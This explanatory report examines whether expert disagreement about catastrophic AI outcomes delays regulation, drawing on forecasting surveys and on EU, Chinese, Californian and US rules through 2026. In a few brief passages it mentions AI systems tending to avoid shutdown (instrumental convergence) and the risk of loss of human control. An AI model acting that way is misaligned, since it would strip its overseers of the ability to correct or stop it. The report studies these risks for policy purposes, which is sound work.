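# Does expert disagreement over extreme AI outcomes delay regulation?

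## The claim and how it can be tested

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how the most advanced systems will affect humanity. Some expect a disaster as severe as human extinction, others expect great gains in health and wealth, and many fall in between. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that month. Other leading researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, consider the danger close to nil. Governments have since debated rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but only some have passed laws. One explanation for slow or missing rules is that lawmakers cannot act while the experts disagree.

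### The causal chain

The explanation has four steps: experts differ widely, lawmakers notice, lawmakers cannot tell whom to believe, and they therefore adopt no rule or adopt one later than they otherwise would have. Each step needs its own evidence, because if any step is false, something other than disagreement is holding up the rule.

Expert disagreement is hard for lawmakers to miss. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of technological prediction, describes policy leaders as often deferring to a community of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. Deferring gives legislators little direction when that community disagrees over whether AI threatens human existence or will be entirely good. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology think tank, wrote in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that some experts warn, others dismiss the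 warnings, and policymakers cannot know which group is right.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this predicament the novice/2-expert problem. A layperson hears two specialists contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that they trust enough to judge between them. Goldman compared the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a layperson can run similar checks on a scientist, and did not conclude that the answer is no. For AI forecasts, the available checks are poor. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that "experts disagree wildly" about what to expect and that there is no good, neutral way to decide between them.

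The claim that confusion leads to inaction is less certain, and the same witnesses do not support it. Omaar, a critic of doomsday talk, concluded that policymakers would have to deal with the risk anyway, and suggested an institute to watch for the arrival of human-level AI. Toner called a "wait and see" approach "totally inadequate" and asked for disclosure requirements, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that researchers disagree about scenarios running from fantastically good to terrible, and that public policy should therefore aim to avoid the catastrophic ones. These people were giving advice, which legislators may well ignore, and were not describing how legislators behave. But lawmakers who cannot choose between experts can still act, so anyone who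 blames disagreement for delay has to show that lawmakers do respond to it by holding back.

The claim also assumes that a rule would have come sooner had the experts agreed, which depends on what they would have agreed about. A rule might well come sooner if every researcher shared Hinton's fears, but if they all accepted LeCun's view, there would probably be no rule on extinction risk. Compared with that second outcome, disagreement has kept regulation possible. The claim therefore makes sense only as a comparison with a world in which experts agree that the danger is serious.

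### Terms

*Expert disagreement* means that qualified people give different forecasts or judgements on the same question. Field (2025) cites an extreme example in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

*Perceived disagreement* is how divided lawmakers or the public believe experts are, which may differ from how divided they actually are. A voter who thinks climate scientists are evenly split over whether humans are warming the planet perceives a dispute that barely exists. Ding, Maibach and colleagues noted in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (2011) that organised opponents of climate legislation have tried to instil a belief of that kind. The distinction matters because a real dispute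 can stall a bill only if legislators have heard of it, and a dispute they wrongly believe exists can stall one too.

A *binding rule* is a legal duty with a penalty attached. A statute that fined developers for releasing an untested model would qualify. This definition excludes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all of which Toner listed as voluntary.

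*Regulatory delay* is the time between a credible warning of harm and a binding rule against it, minus the time needed for drafting and debate. If scientists gave a credible warning in 2000, the rule arrived in 2015, and drafting and debate needed three years, the delay was twelve years. Both the time a legislature needs and the date a warning became credible are matters of judgement. The date is hard to settle when experts who dispute the danger also dispute whether the warning was credible.

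*Regulatory paralysis* is the extreme case, in which a legislature adopts no binding rule at all. The US Congress is the obvious example, since it had still not imposed rules on AI when ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) appeared in September 2026. Until a legislature acts, nobody can tell paralysis from a long delay.

The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Insurers can use long records to price house fires, but legislators worried about superhuman AI have no such records, and experts dispute what kind of thing it would be. Field's survey of 111 AI specialists found that their beliefs clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool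 and AI as an uncontrollable agent. These views differ on how the system works as well as on the odds. Deep uncertainty can also exist without disagreement, since every expert could answer "I don't know". A legislature might respond quite differently to that shared ignorance than to confident experts who contradict each other.

### What experts disagree about

Experts may disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how beneficial AI will be, or which rules would help. People often conflate these disagreements, but the claim that disagreement delays regulation means something different for each.

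Most of the public argument is about how likely extreme outcomes are. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the cases that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. It traced their differences mainly to causal models, forecasts and ideas of what intelligence and control are, and much less to moral values. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and people's public arguments may differ from their real reasons. Still, if the finding holds, evidence could in principle narrow the dispute more easily than it could narrow a clash of values. However, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion produced little convergence.

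A person can also believe there is a real chance of disaster and still oppose a rule because it would sacrifice too much medical progress or economic growth. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments should regulate catastrophic risks they cannot measure, but concedes that a rule may be unjustified if policymakers expect the innovation it impedes to be worth more than the harm it prevents.

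Experts can also disagree about which rule to choose. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described two camps of experts and advocates in Washington, one afraid of future catastrophe and the other focused on present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. Both camps believed that AI poses serious risks and that government should regulate it, but they feuded over which harms deserved attention and so never united.

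A legislature can get stuck in the same way when its members agree about the danger but not about the remedy. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several separate safety bills in Congress in September 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks and federal law to override state laws on AI development for three years. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" and a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and another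 override of state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. No bill had enough support to pass.

All these sponsors took the danger seriously enough to legislate on it. They disagreed about who should do the testing, who could stop a release, and whether states should keep their own laws. Knowing the exact chance of catastrophe would not settle any of those questions. Congress as a whole was less united than the sponsors. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry was exaggerating the threat to humanity, but ABC News found that lawmakers in both parties agreed more guardrails were necessary, even as narrow bills failed.

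### Four competing explanations

Expert disagreement may itself stall lawmakers, but there are three other possible explanations for delay. One is that interested parties manufacture doubt, or exploit honest doubt, to avoid regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites precedents in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for high standards of evidence served to play down risks.

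Another view is that a government with poor evidence is right to wait before it restricts a useful technology. The remaining explanation is that party politics, money and rivalry with China would delay AI rules even if every expert agreed.

These views can overlap. Arnold and Toner thought that the feud between the two camps was helping to leave technology lobbyists unopposed, in which case disagreement and money both contributed to the delay. People who defend waiting may accept the whole causal chain and deny only that the result is a failure. The claim conflicts most sharply with the political explanation, because the claim implies that a rule would have arrived sooner if the experts had agreed that the danger was serious, and the political explanation implies that it would not.

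### Why one case cannot settle it

In the autumn of 2026, experts disagreed about extreme AI outcomes and Congress passed no law, but there were other possible reasons for its inaction. President Trump opposed restrictions and called the issue a "hoax", Johnson feared losing the lead to China, an election was weeks away, and the parties were fighting over preemption. Congress had also been reluctant to regulate the technology industry for years. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety had stalled repeatedly, even though it involved no dispute about human extinction. Because several of these causes might have been enough on their own, this case can't show whether Congress would have passed a law without the expert dispute.

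Causes can also combine. Disagreement might do little harm until a rich industry opposes a rule, and then give the industry's allies a respectable reason to vote no. A law that passes amid controversy is also hard to interpret, because the controversy may have slowed or weakened it. Four kinds of evidence can test the claim better than an account of a single case.

One way to test the claim is to compare cases. If disagreement causes delay, regulation should take longer for harms that experts dispute than for similar harms on which they agree. The most informative cases are those that break this pattern, where a legislature acted during a dispute or failed to act despite agreement. A correlation alone would prove little, because an industry with much to lose may pay both to spread doubt and to lobby against regulation. Doubt and delay would then occur together even if lobbying caused all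 of the delay. The dispute may also have started because a rule was proposed.

If expert disagreement delays regulation, legislators who hold back should at least sometimes say that they cannot tell which experts to believe. The members of Congress whom Roll Call and ABC News quoted in September 2026 mostly gave other reasons. Johnson argued that companies could police themselves. Senator John Barrasso pointed to a tight calendar and other priorities, and Senator Ted Cruz wondered whether the parties could agree. Senator Rick Scott asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it had not balanced a budget. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner. These statements count somewhat against the claim, but politicians do not always give their real reasons, and expert disagreement can influence them without being mentioned. For example, Johnson could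 call the fears exaggerated without embarrassment partly because some eminent researchers do too.

If regulation depends on expert agreement, it should become more likely as experts converge. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for more government oversight, but Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that Congress had reached no consensus. This was a poor test of the claim because three company heads do not represent the field, they agreed on the need for oversight rather than the odds of catastrophe, and the reports came within days of their appeals. Even these companies disagreed over the Senate talks, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic viewed with scepticism. A fair test needs a lasting change in expert opinion and some years to observe the response.

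Researchers can test the effect of disagreement by giving people the same problem and varying only how much the experts appear to differ. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) did this with 1,000 Americans in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*. Even a small sceptical minority of scientists made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among those who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because people assume near-unanimity unless told otherwise.

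Reducing perceived disagreement may have a weaker effect than increasing it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested messages about scientists' agreement on 10,527 people. A plain statement that scientists agree on human-caused climate change substantially corrected misperceptions of that agreement, by about half a standard deviation, but raised people's own belief in climate change only slightly. Both experiments used members of the public, who do not have to consider party leaders, donors or a legislative calendar, and a drop in survey support for a policy does not show that legislation would be delayed.

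## How far apart expert forecasts of AI outcomes are

Experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe do differ widely. The size of the gap depends on which experts researchers ask, how they define a catastrophe and how they combine the answers. A lawmaker who sees 5% in one survey and 25% in another may be comparing different groups of experts, different events, or both.

### A broad panel's forecasts in 2026

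The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The organisers picked 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists at non-profits. The organisers also survey the public and superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. Respondents give numerical forecasts and write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

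Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe within five years that killed more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people at today's population. They also gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

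| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for the two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the figures without a scenario come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

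An expert's overall forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve, and many experts have recently been wrong about that. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than many panellists probably did. It is much weaker evidence about the danger, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon outperform scientists and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

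The panel thought a smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The US export-control order of 12 June 2026 did not count, because it covered models that Anthropic had already released. Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. Those who expected a later one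 argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its publication. The main reasons that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for expecting delay do not include disagreement among experts.

### The spread behind the medians

Experts' forecasts can differ widely around the median. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median of their answers, given in August and September 2025, was 60%. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30% and another quarter above 81%. The lowest tenth gave 10% or less, and the highest tenth 95% or more.

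The experts differed as much about medicine. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected less than 10%. These questions are much easier to define than questions about human extinction, and we will know the answers sooner.

On many questions, Murphy and colleagues also asked each expert for a range around their best guess, which let them separate experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts from disagreement between experts. Across the panel's first three surveys, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. This suggests that lawmakers who blame their difficulty on expert disagreement would face much of the same difficulty if the experts agreed. The surveys covered AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects,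 so the split may be different for catastrophes.

Professional background explains little of the spread. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The forecasts a committee heard would therefore depend far more on which individuals it invited than on whether they were economists or computer scientists.

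### How the choice of experts changes the answer

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than the LEAP panel. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set ranged from 5% to 95%.

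The selection of respondents explains part of the gap with LEAP. People who consider the danger negligible rarely work on preventing it, the organisers chose whom to invite, and the results cover only attendees who agreed to make their answers public. These respondents have thought about the subject more than most people, and their estimates could still be right, but the 25% figure does not represent the view of AI experts in general. The question was also broader than LEAP's. It covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and people could lose control of their future without 10% of them dying. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

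The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project whose organisers recruited 22 participants because they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, which is lower by a factor of more than 160. As mentioned earlier, months of discussion produced little convergence. The project shows how far apart informed people can remain, but because the organisers selected for disagreement, it can't show how common either position is.

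The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes an earlier tournament that compared larger groups. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert at 3%, and the median general specialist in existential risk at 4.75%. There were so few AI experts that the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from 0.49% to 10%.

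Individual answers differed far more than the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Much of that ratio comes from people choosing between probabilities like one in a billion and one in a trillion. That choice would make no difference to a legislator, though the gap between 0.38% and 3% might.

The tournament also paid participants for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. When the institute later checked the short-term forecasts, it found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and their long-term estimates of risk. Concerned and sceptical experts had made similar near-term predictions. Lawmakers therefore could not have used these results to decide which experts' long-term estimates to trust.

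*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the largest survey, is older than LEAP but covers far more of the people who build AI. It reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues and who responded in October 2023. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, and seniority made little difference to the answers.

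That 5% matches LEAP's median for 2100, but the two figures are for different events. The 2023 question had no deadline and assumed that extremely capable machines would exist. LEAP's question had a deadline, did not assume such machines in its basic version, and counted only outcomes with hundreds of millions of deaths.

### How definitions and wording change it

Experts give catastrophe a much higher probability when the threshold for it is much lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, whereas LEAP's median for 2030 was 0.3%. The MIT researchers counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms or privacy as a catastrophe, so an event could qualify while killing fewer than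 a hundredth of the people that LEAP's definition requires, or nobody. They also reported mean probabilities, which a few very high answers can raise, and asked respondents to assume that nobody would take additional precautions.

The experts in that study answered in three rounds in late 2025, according to *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*. They also gave estimates for a world in which governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. In that case, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, the University of Queensland (2026) reported. These experts evidently thought precautions would help, whatever their exact starting estimates.

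Forecasts can change with the form of a question even when the event stays the same. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events, gave a median of one in 30 million. AI researchers' answers also vary with the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, and Grace and colleagues could not fully explain it. Differences in wording probably also account for some of the apparent disagreement between surveys.

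### Why experts disagree

Experts who expect very capable AI soon expect less time for safeguards to be developed. The median safety leader surveyed in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. They took AGI to mean AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. LEAP used a different definition, roughly AI that outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it around 2050. But timing cannot account for the whole gap in risk estimates. Even when LEAP's experts assumed very rapid progress, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 10%. Among the safety leaders, earlier AGI dates were only weakly associated with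 higher risk estimates.

*Why They Disagree*, the analysis of podcast interviews mentioned earlier, used several language models to break 209 conclusions about existential risk into their premises, including those the speakers left unstated. It then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so the two sides disagreed about them much less than one would expect from how often they cited them.

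One pair in *Why They Disagree* is LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are close to 0% and 99%. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any system that attacks them. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that an extinction leaves no second chance. He thinks guaranteeing permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even as it modified itself. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Experiments on current systems provide only indirect evidence on either question.

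Field proposed a simpler explanation, that many sceptics do not know AI safety research. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to try to do some of the same things, such as avoid shutdown. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

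Unfamiliarity may well explain some scepticism, but the survey can't show how much. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The correlations were modest, and short readings on AI risk barely changed respondents' opinions. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

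Experts also make different assumptions about governments. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt protective rules. A legislator might therefore take a low estimate as a reason not to regulate, even though the forecaster had assumed that governments would regulate.

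### How the method of combining forecasts matters

Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 18.4% and the median is 5%. Forecasting researchers sometimes use the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three forecasts become odds of about 0.001, 0.0526 and 1. Their product is about 0.0000527, and its cube root is about 0.0375. Converting back to a probability, 0.0375 ÷ 1.0375, gives 3.6%.

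All three calculations are correct, but the highest result is five times the lowest. If a rule were worth its cost only when the chance of catastrophe exceeded 10% (its break-even probability), it would be justified under the mean but not under the other two averages.

The methods also respond differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
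|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 5% | 7.2% |

Lowering the smallest forecast a hundredfold hardly changes the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three-quarters. A single forecast of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other experts thought. The mean is more sensitive to high forecasts, so one alarmed expert can raise it a good deal. The median stays the same when the lowest forecast falls or the highest rises, which protects it from exaggeration but also means it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried expert is.

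The mean is the natural choice for a legislator who thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, because it then equals the overall probability of catastrophe. It is less suitable if experts can choose their numbers to influence people. Researchers often report a median, a mean or both without saying which should guide policy. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean forecast of extremely bad outcomes in the surveys by Grace and colleagues fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A newspaper could have reported either that AI researchers were growing less worried or that nothing had changed, depending on which figure it used.

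### What experts agree on

Most experts think that very good and very bad outcomes are both possible. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers considered good outcomes from highly capable AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. LEAP's experts gave similarly mixed forecasts. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and weeks later their median forecast put the chance of a serious AI disaster by 2050 above 50%.

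Most researchers also support taking precautions. In 2023, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

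Experts in the MIT study assigned the main responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Some employees of AI developers also want governments involved. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement contains no probability of catastrophe, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Signing was voluntary, however, so the number of signatories is not a measure of how many of their colleagues disagreed.

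Experts have been divided on whether to slow AI progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved towards caution between the two surveys, but they asked different questions, and researchers who favour slower progress may still disagree on a law to bring it about.

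## What governments have done about AI since 2023

Expert disagreement can only have delayed regulation if regulation is late. Counting from the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, it is late in only some places. By early December 2026, the European Union, China and California had binding AI rules in force, New York's were weeks from taking effect, and the US Congress had passed no binding rules on frontier AI.

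Which harms a rule covers also matters. Legislators can regulate biased hiring software without predicting whether AI will cause extinction, so such a law is weak evidence of how they handle the dispute over extreme outcomes.

| Takes effect | Measure | Legal force | Harms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | China's measures on generative AI | Binding | Everyday harms, political content |
| Oct 2023 | US order that developers report safety tests of the largest models | Binding until President Trump rescinded it in Jan 2025 | Catastrophic and everyday |
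| Feb 2025 | EU bans on practices such as social scoring | Binding | Everyday |
| May 2025 | US Take It Down Act on fake intimate images | Binding | Everyday |
| Aug 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding, with fines from Aug 2026 | Catastrophic and everyday |
| Jan 2026 | California's SB 53 | Binding | Catastrophic |
| June 2026 | US order on pre-release access to models | Voluntary | Cyberattacks |
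| June 2026 | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding for 18 days | Cyberattacks |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Voluntary | Serious AI incidents |
| Dec 2026 | EU ban on "nudifier" apps | Binding | Everyday |
| Jan 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Catastrophic |
| Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | EU rules for high-risk systems | Binding, but postponed | Everyday |

### The European Union

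The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planned to regulate AI mainly according to its use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, notes that the Parliament and the Council of member governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which can do many different tasks. The EU published the finished law in July 2024.

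Under that chapter, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can sign a code of practice from July 2025 to help show that they comply. The main risks it requires them to assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. EU rules therefore cover the danger that Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about, and because the amount of computing triggers the duties, no official has to decide how likely that danger is.

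The EU AI Act's duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). August 2026 is the date that matters, because a rule is not binding without a penalty. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR.

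Enforcement has started gently. The European Commission called its technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice," and providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

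Meanwhile, the EU postponed a different part of the Act through the "digital omnibus" on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026. The Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the postponed rules would have begun to apply.

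Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, the omnibus delayed the rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The omnibus repealed nothing already in force and added two bans, including one on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

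The official reasons for the postponement were late technical standards and, according to the European Parliament, slow progress in setting up national authorities, neither of which concerns extinction. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following the standards, which the Commission had requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as help for companies that preserves the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only given itself more time.

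Lawfare notes that the postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The EU therefore delayed rules on everyday harms, which experts dispute relatively little, but kept to its schedule for the rules on catastrophic harms. If expert disagreement were the main cause of delay, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is imperfect, because the postponed high-risk rules affect far more businesses and depend on standards that did not exist. But it shows that a legislature can postpone a rule for reasons that would remain even if experts agreed about catastrophic risk.

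### China

China acted sooner than the EU. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data, label some of the output and keep out content that threatens state power or national unity. Services capable of influencing public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and in practice regulators expect companies to do both before launch.

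These rules are strict, but they mostly concern what a system tells its users. They do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover one that became dangerous inside a laboratory. A national safety framework published in September 2025 addresses loss of human control, but it is guidance and has no penalties. The government's decision to control what chatbots say about politics did not depend on whether AI researchers agreed about extinction. China's speed is therefore evidence that governments are able to regulate AI, but only weak evidence about how they respond to disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

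### California and New York

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law specifically about AI catastrophe, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. SB 53 covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

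These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send summaries to the state. This requirement covers some of the laboratory risks that China's measures leave out. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

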